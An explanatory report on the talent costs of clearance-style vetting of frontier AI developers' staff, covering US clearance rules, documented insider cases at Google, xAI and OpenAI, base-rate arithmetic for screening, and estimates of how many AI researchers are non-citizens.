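# What intelligence-grade staff vetting would cost frontier AI developers in talent

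## What is intelligence-grade vetting, and how does it differ from a company background check?

Intelligence-grade vetting means checking staff as thoroughly as a government checks people who handle its secrets, whether a government agency or the company itself does the checking. The checks cover a person's foreign relatives, finances and private conduct, and continue for as long as the person holds the job. One proposal for keeping foreign governments from getting what frontier AI developers make is to vet the developers' staff this way. Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

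The proposal would make it harder for frontier developers to hire and keep researchers. They recruit from all over the world, but the US government normally clears only its own citizens, and a researcher who dislikes the questions may find another employer who asks fewer. How much harder depends a good deal on what the vetting involves and which "foreign" researchers the rules would cover.

### What a spy would want

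A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, that it learned in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model. RAND (2024), a non-profit research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It also cites an estimate that running a finished model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). These figures are two years old, but they show why a state might prefer theft to research, since a thief has to pay to run the model but not to train it. The developer also can't monitor a stolen copy or enforce its rules on use.

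Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how used to build a model, and they are held in code, in documents and in people's heads. RAND's researchers left them out of their study, partly because they are much harder to secure than a model's weights. A model's architecture (its structure before training begins) is small enough to leave a building "in the mind of an engineer", and many more people need to know it than need to copy the weights. Insights are also quick to use. As the former White House cyber official Andrew Grotto pointed out in Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024), somebody who steals a chip design still has to build the hardware, whereas a rival can use stolen code almost at once.

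A third way to copy a model, distillation, requires no insider, so staff vetting does not prevent it. An outsider sends the model large numbers of questions and trains a cheaper model on the answers. Distillation is the main subject of the American complaint in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

RAND also proposed five security levels for protecting weights, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the strongest attacker that a system at that level can probably stop. At SL1 this is an amateur, and at SL2 a professional who makes a moderate or untargeted effort. SL3 adds organised cybercrime and insiders, meaning people with authorised access who steal, leak or sabotage. A system at SL4 should withstand most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups, and one at SL5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The levels have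 no legal force. RAND drew them up after interviewing 32 experts, who generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. The demands on staff grow with each level. RAND's list of attacks includes "candidate placement", in which a state gets its own person hired. A background check is the natural defence against this, and the question is how thorough it has to be.

### How a US clearance works

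The deepest checks in common use are those for a security clearance, a government decision that a person may have access to classified information. The process starts with a government need for that person's access. Under *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, a firm "cannot apply for its own" eligibility. A government agency or a contractor that already has clearance must sponsor it, and the firm must need classified access for a legitimate government requirement. It must also satisfy officials that foreign owners do not have too much influence over it, and its senior manager, its security officer and the head of its insider-threat programme must all be eligible for access themselves. Employees are considered after that, and they too need a reason to see classified material.

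This is an obstacle for frontier developers. Model weights are commercial property, and unless the government classifies them, the engineers who look after them don't need classified information to do their jobs. A company that only wants those engineers checked therefore has no grounds to request a clearance. A defence contract can change this for some staff. OpenAI signed one worth $200 million in 2025, according to Wilkins in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*. An agency could sponsor the employees who need classified material for such work, but the team that trains the next commercial model would still have no sponsor.

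Once an employee has a sponsor, they fill in the SF-86, the government's *Questionnaire for National Security Positions*, which covers homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, drug use and dealings with the police. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the company's security officer may read the form only to check that it is complete, and may not share the answers within the company or use them for any other purpose. A company can submit a candidate for clearance before they start work only if the candidate has accepted a written job offer in writing and will start within 45 days of being cleared.

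Investigators then check the answers against records and interview the applicant and people who know them. The depth of the investigation depends on how much harm someone in the post could do. Tier 5, the most thorough standard investigation, is used for Top Secret clearances. The process can take months, but officials may grant a citizen temporary access in the meantime, normally for no more than a year.

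The decision belongs to an adjudicator, a trained official who applies the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017). The Security Executive Agent is the Director of National Intelligence, acting as the official who sets vetting rules for every agency, and people in the field know the document as SEAD 4. It contains thirteen guidelines, on

- allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference;
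- sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions and criminal conduct;
- the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of information technology.

The adjudicator has no formula for turning these into a decision, and weighs all reliable information about the person, good and bad. *The Adjudicative Process* (2021), from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which handles clearances for industry, calls this the "whole-person concept". Any doubt counts against the applicant.

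Some of the guidelines would affect AI staff in ways that have little to do with spying. Cannabis is legal in California but remains a controlled substance under federal law, so an adjudicator would treat a researcher's use of it as illegal drug use. Sudden wealth is a warning sign, but applicants can address the concern by showing that the money came from a legal source, such as company shares. Housemates of any citizenship can also raise a concern if living with them makes the applicant easier to pressure.

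### Foreign influence and foreign preference: one applicant

Guidelines B (foreign influence) and C (foreign preference) matter most for this workforce. Vera, an invented applicant, was born in Novosibirsk, came to the United States for a doctorate and became a US citizen four years ago. Her employer, an AI developer, wants her to work on its classified contract. Her mother still lives in Novosibirsk, and they talk every Sunday. Vera owns half of the family flat there and has kept her Russian passport.

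The mother and the flat fall under Guideline B. Having a foreign relative is not disqualifying in itself. The adjudicator has to judge whether the contact creates a "heightened risk" that someone could exploit, pressure or coerce Vera, partly by considering whether the relative's government is known to target Americans for secrets. Russia's is, so she starts at a disadvantage. She cannot argue that the contact is casual and infrequent, because she calls her mother every week. Her better argument is that her ties to the United States are so deep and longstanding that she would resolve any conflict in its favour. A husband, children and fifteen years in California would support that argument more than a rented room and a four-year-old naturalisation certificate. The flat matters only if it is worth enough to her that somebody could use it as leverage, which it probably isn't on an AI researcher's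 pay.

If Vera's mother lived in Ottawa and nothing else changed, most of the worry under Guideline B would go away, though Vera would be no more trustworthy than before. Much of what the guideline measures is the behaviour of another government.

Vera's Russian passport falls under Guideline C, which covers people who have acted as though they preferred another country to the United States. Holding a second citizenship and using its rights do not disqualify a US citizen unless they conflict with US interests or she tries to hide them. Vera has been a Russian citizen since birth, which counts in her favour. She would be in trouble if she had failed to declare the passport when required, used it to leave the United States, or applied for a job with the Russian government.

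It is hard to say whether she gets the clearance. Two adjudicators might well disagree, and the rule about doubt pushes close cases towards refusal. But people with awkward ties are sometimes approved. In one Department of Defense (2017) case, officials objected to an applicant's ties to Afghanistan under Guideline B, and the applicant asked for a hearing and won. That case concerned access to sensitive but unclassified information, so it is also a small precedent for using clearance-style judgement on such material.

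### After the decision

A person who gets a clearance signs a non-disclosure agreement with the government before seeing anything classified. Under continuous vetting, agencies then run automated searches of criminal, financial and other records for as long as the person remains eligible, instead of waiting years for the next full investigation. Cleared people also have to report things about themselves, such as private foreign travel. The Department of Defense (2020) wrote this duty into its rules for all cleared contractor staff. Vera's weekly calls and any trip home would stay on record with the government as long as she kept the work.

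Some posts, mostly in the intelligence agencies, also require a polygraph, a machine that records breathing, pulse and sweating while an examiner asks questions. Its use is covered by a separate directive, SEAD 2, in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Policy Guidance*. Under SEAD 4, an agency may not act against anyone solely because of the examiner's technical reading, without significant information to support it. However, refusing a required polygraph, the interview or the forms normally leads to denial of the clearance. An adjudicator would therefore treat a researcher who refuses on principle much like one who fails the vetting.

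### Citizens, and one narrow exception

Only US citizens are normally eligible for a security clearance. *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens*, published by ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, traces the rule to Executive Order 12968, the presidential order on access to classified information. A green card (permanent residence) does not meet the requirement, according to the law firm Tully Legal. Naturalised citizens meet the citizenship requirement just as those born in the country do, and a naturalisation certificate is good proof.

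The exception is the Limited Access Authorization. Officials can grant one when a non-citizen has unusual skills that a specific government contract urgently needs and no cleared or clearable citizen is readily available. A leading AI researcher could plausibly have such skills, so a developer might hope to bring in its foreign staff this way, but the authorisation is narrow. According to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, it goes no higher than Secret, covers one programme, lapses when that programme ends, and still requires a full Tier 5 investigation. A senior government official must endorse the request, and the employer needs an export licence or a formal decision that the information may be disclosed. The federal rules also exclude intelligence information and anything the government has not found releasable to the person's own country, which presumably leaves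 almost nothing that a citizen of China could see.

### Four groups that people confuse

Arguments about foreign AI talent often slide between four groups of people, and the vetting rules treat them very differently.

*Foreign-born* people were born outside the United States, whatever their citizenship now. *Foreign-educated* people took a degree abroad, and some of them are Americans by birth. *Non-citizens* are people without US citizenship, including permanent residents and refugees. *Foreign person* is a term in US export law for someone who is not a citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, and the government may require a licence for it.

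| Invented researcher | Belongs to | Can hold a clearance? | Foreign person in export law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Mumbai, US citizen since 2020 | Foreign-born | Yes, if the vetting goes well | No |
| Born in Ohio, doctorate from Cambridge | Foreign-educated | Yes, if the vetting goes well | No |
| Born in Lyon, US degrees, green card | Foreign-born, non-citizen | No | No |
| Refugee from Iran, US degrees, not yet a citizen | Foreign-born, non-citizen | No | No |
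| Born and educated in Beijing, on a US work visa | All four | No | Yes |

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) repeats a finding by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70 per cent of leading US-based AI researchers in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That group includes people who could hold a clearance, such as the Mumbai and Ohio researchers, so the figure is not the share whom a clearance rule would shut out. The rule would exclude the last three people in the table, while an order about foreign persons, such as the one that the US government sent Anthropic in June 2026, would apply only to the last.

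### What companies check now

An ordinary American employer confirms a new hire's identity, right to work, degrees and past jobs, and often pays an outside agency to search criminal records. It doesn't ask about relatives abroad, and it repeats the check only if something goes wrong. Aviv Nahum, who runs a start-up that sells software for detecting insider risk, says employers verify who someone is and then trust what they do, so they miss threats that develop after hiring. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but continuous vetting for security clearances is based on the same observation.

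A company that did its own deeper vetting would have some advantages over the government. It could vet anyone, citizen or not, without a sponsor, and choose which staff to cover. But it would have no access to the classified counterintelligence information that adjudicators can use, along with unclassified information, to assess an applicant's risk under Guideline B. It would also have a weaker deterrent against lying, because a lie on the SF-86 can be a federal crime, while a lie to an employer usually risks only the job.

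The law also makes vetting harder, at least in California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters. Under the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that buys an investigative report on someone must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get written permission, and let the person ask for a copy. These rules are sensible for ordinary job applicants, but awkward when the report explains why the employer suspects a link to a foreign intelligence service. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that the requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence at all, according to Just Security.

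Most of what is known about the developers' vetting comes from press reports with unnamed sources. In June 2024 PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns* relayed a Financial Times report that Google and OpenAI had begun to screen employees and recruits more tightly, and that the venture capital firm Sequoia was urging some of its companies to do the same. OpenAI had advertised for an insider-risk investigator the month before, according to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024). John Carlin, a former Justice Department official who advises companies on the subject, told Axios that year that some smaller firms "just haven't thought about it at all".

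The next reports, in July 2025, were mostly about access. OpenAI had cut the number of people who could see sensitive work, which it calls "information tenting", and had put fingerprint locks on its offices. Its computers could reach outside networks only with specific approval. Wilkins, who also relays the Financial Times here, suspects that the company may have been as worried about Meta's recruiters as about China. TechRadar's *OpenAI is reportedly upping security following rumored foreign threats* adds that while OpenAI was developing its o1 model, only pre-approved staff could discuss it in shared offices. The coverage contains very little about vetting. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) mentions "enhanced vetting of staff", which could mean anything from a second reference call to an interview about relatives in China.

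*AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, a 2026 Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint, describes how OpenAI trains its staff. In one scenario, according to people familiar with the sessions, a spy with a child befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground and starts asking about work. Staff also learn to leave clothes with the company logo at home, wipe whiteboards in case someone has recruited the cleaners, and be wary of sudden romantic interest. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings. This training helps loyal employees notice an approach, but it doesn't identify those who have already agreed to help a spy. The clearance system tries to find them through repeated questions about money and foreign ties.

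The reported measures mainly limit access and teach staff caution, and none of the reports describes a check as deep as a Tier 5 investigation. The government has offered to help. In June 2026, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and it lists "assisting with personnel vetting" among the kinds of help. Just Security's contributors suggest that the agencies keep the counterintelligence information and send the company only a recommendation on whether to give a person access. That would deal with the California problem and with the company's lack of classified information. It could also cover staff who can never hold a clearance, if the agencies agree to vet non-citizens who do no classified work.

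## Have insiders stolen from AI companies, and would vetting have stopped them?

A company that vets its staff will lose some of them, and the main reason to accept that is the theft vetting might prevent. Insiders have taken secrets from AI companies. The three best-documented cases involve engineers at Google, xAI and OpenAI. As far as is publicly known, all three concern documents or conversations, not model weights. Only the Google case has ended in a criminal conviction.

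### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019 and worked on the supercomputers that train its AI models. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he copied confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors put the number at more than 500 and later at more than 1,000, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. A Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered to make him its chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, to build similar systems there. Prosecutors said he told Google about neither the offer nor his company. They also said he had an intern use his badge to make it look as if he was in the office while he was promoting Zhisuan in China, according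 to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August, ruling that prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended, while he was copying the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme only in late 2023, months after the copying stopped. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison for the thefts, more than the standard range of zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret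 theft*. On the findings that still stand, he stole to start his own business and at most hoped for the Chinese state's support.

A clearance-style check of Ding in 2019 would probably have found nothing worse than Chinese citizenship and Chinese relatives, because his dealings with Rongshu began three years later. Cleared staff must also keep reporting foreign travel and outside work, and that requirement would have had a better chance of catching him. He might have lied about both, as he did to Google, but the government could have checked his travel against its own records of who flies in and out of the country.

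Google's monitoring detected Ding's uploads late. According to the 2024 indictment, the company noticed in December 2023 that he was uploading files while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted them. Google found the year of earlier uploads only after it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive.

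### Xuechen Li at xAI

In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Li, a Chinese national with a Stanford doctorate who was one of about twenty early engineers on its Grok model. According to The San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* (2025), the company alleges that he sold about $7 million of his xAI shares, copied confidential documents to a personal system on the day the last of the money became available, and resigned three days later with a job offer from OpenAI. It also alleges that he deleted logs and renamed files to hide the copying, and that he later admitted the copying in writing.

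xAI sued OpenAI as well, and lost. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled that it had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take anything, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). She dismissed the suit with prejudice, as Chen reported in *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out* (2026), so xAI cannot file the same claim again. The ruling did not decide whether Li took the files.

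If he did steal from xAI, the motive was probably his own career, and nobody has alleged that a state was involved. It is hard to think of a hiring question that would have helped. His sudden wealth would not have troubled an adjudicator either, since it came from xAI shares. Closely monitoring engineers who are about to leave for bulk copying would have been more useful. xAI accepted his signed statement that he had returned everything, so it presumably discovered the copying afterwards.

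### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

The most recent case looks the most like spying, although the charge is eavesdropping. Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer with a US green card, joined OpenAI in July 2025. FBI agents arrested him on 9 October 2026. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, an offense that carries up to five years in prison.

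The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) gives the complaint's main allegations. On 30 September, OpenAI staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company worked out that someone had installed it around 28 September. Cameras elsewhere in the office had filmed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to use it or attend meetings there.

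The recorder was a small circuit board that sells for $24 on Amazon, and OpenAI recovered no files from its memory card, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man*. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan had asked a workplace tool where the company's leaders met. They also cite a chatbot account linked to his wife, where someone had asked how to build a voice-activated recorder and encrypt its memory card. After the discovery, OpenAI put a camera in the room, and it filmed Alfozan checking behind the television, according to the complaint. A bag left in another room held his wallet, identification and a similar recorder, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). He, his wife and another relative had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia.

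OpenAI fired him and said in October that it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. That statement does not cover what people said in meetings, which can also carry algorithmic insights out of a company. The complaint describes meetings at OpenAI about unpublished research, product plans and dealings with the government.

Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. One of his lawyers, William Pernik, called the allegations "wholly out of character", said that Alfozan had booked the flight beforehand, and warned people not to draw conclusions from his nationality. Pernik also pointed out that prosecutors had not charged Alfozan as a foreign agent. They have used that charge in a Saudi case before, against three men, two of them former Twitter employees. A jury convicted one of the former employees, Ahmad Abouammo, an American citizen,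 in 2022.

The court proceedings have gone back and forth since:

- On 19 October Judge Alex Tse refused bail, citing a "significant" risk that Alfozan would flee.
- On 27 October came an indictment for interception, with no count of trade-secret theft or espionage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026).
- On 23 November prosecutors said that they had found hundreds of audio files on his computer, including dozens of OpenAI meetings and conversations from throughout September. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) adds that some recordings appeared to be on Dropbox, and that his phone held a photograph of a confidential partnership document. Prosecutors also said that he had been in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government.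 His lawyer had argued three days earlier that he had no "special or covert ties" to it.
- On 24 November Tse released him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Prosecutors had told the court the week before that they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage, trade-secret theft or work for a foreign government, though at the hearing one of them said that Alfozan had trade-secret material on his computer.
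- On 25 November prosecutors asked for his return to custody, and they were due to argue the point on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. His trial is due to start on 20 January, but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

Alfozan's motive remains unclear. A court filing described by The Indian Express alleges that he used an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers, and that a Saudi royal was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture. The allegations could point to a state, a future employer or personal ambition, which may be hard to tell apart because the alleged recruiter is a royal.

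Of the three engineers, only Alfozan had a background in which a hiring check might have found something. He is listed as a venture partner at RAED Ventures, an investment firm in Riyadh, and joined it at about the same time as a Saudi prince. He has also said on a podcast that he always meant to go home eventually. An adjudicator applying the clearance guidelines would have questions about foreign influence and outside activities. But many honest engineers from abroad invest at home and plan to go back, and a reviewer in July 2025 would have had no recordings. The check might have led OpenAI to watch him more closely, but probably not to turn him down.

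OpenAI's security staff found the recorder within about two days, and an arrest followed little more than a week later. But if prosecutors are right about the files on the suspect's computer, he had by then been recording meetings for most of September.

### People who passed the checks and spied anyway

The US government vets people much harder than any AI company does, and some of those it cleared have still betrayed it. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold the names of American agents to Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994. He passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991, and paid $540,000 in cash for a house on a government salary. Robert Hanssen of the FBI spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 to 2001. The FBI never gave him a polygraph, and when his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, reported a suspicion about him in 1990, the bureau did not follow up. It eventually identified him from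 a file bought from a Russian source.

Both men joined their agencies years before they started spying, so they would have passed even a perfect check when they were hired. Ana Montes is a better test of hiring checks because she agreed to work for Cuba before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985. She still got her clearance and stayed until 2001. Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, gave a vast collection of secret documents to journalists in 2013. He objected to what the agency was doing, and questions about debts and foreign relatives are a poor way to find such objections.

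Katherine Herbig, a researcher at the Defense Department's personnel security centre, studied 209 Americans involved in espionage between 1947 and 2015. More of them had volunteered than had been recruited. Several million people hold clearances at any one time, and the small number of known spies among them could mean that vetting works well, that hardly anyone wants to spy, or that agencies miss many spies.

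### Why most of the people flagged would be honest

When very few people in a group are spies, even a good test will mostly pick out people who aren't. If five of a developer's 5,000 staff worked for a foreign intelligence service, a check that catches 80 per cent of spies and wrongly flags 3 per cent of honest people would flag about four spies and 150 honest staff. Nobody knows the true number of spies, and it may well be zero.

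| | Spies | Honest staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | 150 | 154 |
| Passed | 1 | 4,845 | 4,846 |
| Total | 5 | 4,995 | 5,000 |

About one flag in 39 is right. If the company dismisses everyone the check flags, it loses 150 honest people to remove four spies, and it still employs the fifth. In general, if *b* is the share of staff who are spies, *s* the share of spies the check catches and *f* the share of honest people it wrongly flags, the proportion of flags that are right is

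*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Catching more spies hardly changes the result. A check that found all five would still flag 150 honest people, so only one flag in 31 would be right. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If the check wrongly flagged one honest person in a thousand instead of three in a hundred, it would flag about nine people, four of them spies. The number of spies matters too, but even with fifty, roughly four flags in five would fall on honest people at the higher false alarm rate.

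In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council, the research arm of the US national academies, considered a fairly accurate polygraph test given to 10,000 hypothetical employees, ten of them spies. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, they would also fail 1,598 innocent people. If they set it to fail fewer innocent people, only 39 would fail, but eight spies would pass. The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for screening federal employees.

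The accuracy of a full background investigation is harder to measure, because an agency that turns someone down never learns whether that person would have spied. The 80 and 3 per cent above are therefore assumptions. Real investigators also ask more questions about a flagged person before deciding, and a second check can clear most of the people flagged by mistake. If the second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, about three spies and four or five honest people would remain flagged, few enough for a security team to investigate.

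The reviewers' mistakes aren't independent. Vera, the invented applicant, would worry the first reviewer because her mother lives in Novosibirsk, and the second reviewer would learn the same fact. The false alarms would fall mostly on people with families in countries that spy on the United States, so an average of 3 per cent could mean almost nobody on one team and a large part of another. A different kind of evidence, such as a log of what someone copied, would better separate honest staff from spies.

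### Deterrence, access and monitoring

Defenders of vetting can fairly reply that famous failures are a biased sample, because the public doesn't hear about applicants who withdrew after seeing the form or whose undisclosed employer was discovered in their first week. Vetting also forces a foreign intelligence service to find recruits with clean records, which takes time. The government's form also helps prosecutors. Their espionage case against Ding failed, and they haven't charged Alfozan with espionage. If Ding had been filling in government forms, a false answer about Rongshu could have been a crime in itself, regardless of whom he meant to benefit.

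The argument for limiting access instead of deepening vetting rests on how much employees can reach. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters, in an article carried by The Indian Express, that anyone with access to the company's code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate, restricted places and that the shared code does not include the weights. If the five are right, one bad hire could learn a great deal, and deeper vetting would make such a hire less likely without reducing what he could learn. Access limits would restrict even a spy who passed vetting, as well as outsiders who break into staff accounts. In July 2026, researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI broke into OpenAI staff accounts and reached the shared code, which background checks on employees could not have prevented.

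Monitoring also has a base-rate problem, because most people who copy a lot of files have a good reason, but its mistakes do less harm. An engineer wrongly flagged for a large download has to answer an email, whereas one wrongly flagged for her relatives may lose her job or never get it. The three AI cases, though few, also favour monitoring. Ding and Li got into trouble over files they had copied (in Li's case, allegedly), and Alfozan over a recorder. No fact available at hiring seems to have played a part in any of these cases. The part of clearance practice that might have caught Ding earlier is the continuing duty to report travel and outside work, which a company could require of its staff without refusing to hire anyone.

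Requiring staff to be eligible for a security clearance would have kept out all three men, since none was a citizen. A rule against foreign persons, as export law defines them, would have missed at least two, because it exempts green card holders. Ding had his green card before he started copying, and Alfozan got his in 2020. But the clearance rule would also exclude every honest non-citizen, and it would have let in Ames, Hanssen, Montes and Snowden. Whether that trade-off is sensible depends heavily on how many of the people who build frontier models are not citizens.

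## How many frontier AI researchers could not hold a clearance?

About 40 per cent of the research staff at a typical frontier developer are probably not US citizens, and so normally couldn't get a clearance. The share at any one company could be as low as 25 per cent or as high as 60. The companies must know their own figures, because every American employer has to record whether a new hire is a citizen, a permanent resident or someone with another right to work. But those figures aren't public, as Just Security points out. Outsiders have to start from studies of where researchers were born or went to university, and then estimate how many have since become citizens.

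### The 70 per cent figure

The estimate that 70 per cent of leading US-based researchers are foreign-born or foreign-educated comes from *Voices of Innovation* by CSET, the Georgetown centre that Just Security cites. Just Security dates the estimate to July 2023, but the group it describes was chosen from people who published AI papers from a US institution between 2010 and 2021. CSET listed the hundred with the most papers, the hundred with the most citations, and the hundred with the highest h-index, a score that rewards having many highly cited papers. The lists overlapped, which left 217 people, and CSET recorded where each was working in September 2022.

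They then searched CVs, LinkedIn profiles and other public sources for any sign that a person was born, went to high school or took a degree abroad. One foreign degree was enough, even for someone born in America, which raises the figure. They left anyone whose background they couldn't establish out of the foreign group, which lowers it. They make no claim about anyone's immigration status. The most common places of origin were China, with 50 researchers, and India, with 14.

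These 217 people are also a poor match for the staff of a frontier developer. About 74 per cent of them worked mainly at universities while they were publishing, and only 34 per cent worked solely in industry by September 2022. Most were late in their careers or had retired. A professor who came from Taiwan in 1985 has had decades to become an American citizen, unlike a 28-year-old who finished her doctorate last summer. The share of non-citizens among CSET's 217 is therefore probably far below 70 per cent. A company with younger staff could have a higher share of non-citizens than that group even if a smaller share of its people came from abroad.

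### Conference authors, and a figure to avoid

Other studies cover researchers with papers accepted by NeurIPS, perhaps the top AI conference, and use the country of a person's first degree as a rough guide to where they come from. MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute, began this series of studies with the 2019 conference.

Just Security cites MacroPolo for the claim that 38 per cent of researchers at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences took their first degree in China. The number appears on a web page called *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, labelled version 3.0, but there is good reason to doubt that MacroPolo produced it. MacroPolo closed in 2025 and said in a notice on the same site that it would publish no new work there. The page names no authors. Its method section describes collecting every author of about 9,000 accepted papers at three conferences, but the total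 is only 4,622 people. NeurIPS 2025 alone had 25,677 authors on 5,823 papers.

The site is inconsistent elsewhere too. The MacroPolo home page gives 47 per cent where the tracker gives 38. An article called *America's Big Lead in AI Research Is Built on Importing Researchers*, dated June 2020 and credited to Ma, Sheehan and Zwetsloot, reports results from a conference held in December 2024. The tracker also gives the share of China-educated researchers who work in China as 11 per cent, but the best current count is 69 per cent.

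The 38 per cent may be a garbled version of a MacroPolo result. In 2022, 38 per cent of the top researchers working at US institutions had a first degree from China and 37 per cent had one from the US, according to VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI*. Among top researchers worldwide that year, 47 per cent had a first degree from China, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023).

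MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* explains that, for the genuine figures, staff drew 186 papers at random from the 2022 conference and looked up all 867 authors on LinkedIn, personal websites and similar sources. The margin of error is 7 percentage points for all authors, and somewhat larger for subgroups such as those working in the United States.

Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China have since continued the series in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026), with a much larger sample of 10,280 NeurIPS 2025 authors. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) describes how they took the data from OpenReview, where authors submit papers and report their own careers, and processed it using AI tools with human checks.

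Of these authors, 57 per cent took a first degree in China and 13 per cent in the United States. These shares are of little use for judging American companies, because most of the Chinese graduates work in China, where no US vetting rule would apply to them. The more useful group is the 34 per cent of authors who work in the United States, about 3,500 people. According to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*, only 34 per cent of this group took their first degree in the United States, so about two-thirds took it elsewhere.

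The Economist did a separate count for the same conference, using a random sample of 600 papers by almost 4,000 researchers. La Nación published the analysis in Spanish as *China está ganando la carrera por el talento de la IA*. About 35 per cent of the researchers at US institutions had earned their first degree in China, and the same share had earned theirs in the United States. The 2019 figures come from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), which uses MacroPolo's original data.

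| NeurIPS authors at US institutions | Authors sampled worldwide | First degree in the US | First degree in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, Sheehan and Zhuang | 675 | 31% | 27% |
| 2022, VnExpress | 867 | 37% | 38% |
| 2025, Hindustan Times | 10,280 | 34% | no figure |
| 2025, La Nación | almost 4,000 | about 35% | about 35% |

The share with an American first degree has stayed between 31 and 37 per cent for six years, and sampling error could explain most of the variation. The sources disagree about whether the Chinese share has risen recently. The Carnegie Endowment reports a four-point rise among US-based authors between 2022 and 2025, while The Economist's figure of 35 per cent is slightly below MacroPolo's 38 per cent for 2022. The difference doesn't matter much for counting non-citizens, because about two-thirds come from abroad either way.

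Another common figure is that about 72 per cent of elite AI researchers have a first degree from outside the United States. *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus, 2025) gives this figure without limiting it to researchers who work in the United States, so it is an even worse guide to how many a clearance rule would exclude.

A first degree is also only a rough guide to where someone grew up. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* gives the example of a member of OpenAI's Sora video team who finished high school in Nanjing and then studied at Berkeley. The tracker would count him as American talent, and it would count an American who went to university in Toronto as Canadian. Counting foreigners as American is probably the more common mistake, because American universities take so many foreign undergraduates, so the true share who came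 from abroad may be a little above two-thirds.

### What is known about company teams

Most conference authors are not company staff. Hindustan Times reports that the Carnegie sample over-represents universities and under-represents industry. Frontier developers also don't publish all of their research, and the sample leaves out anyone without a complete OpenReview profile.

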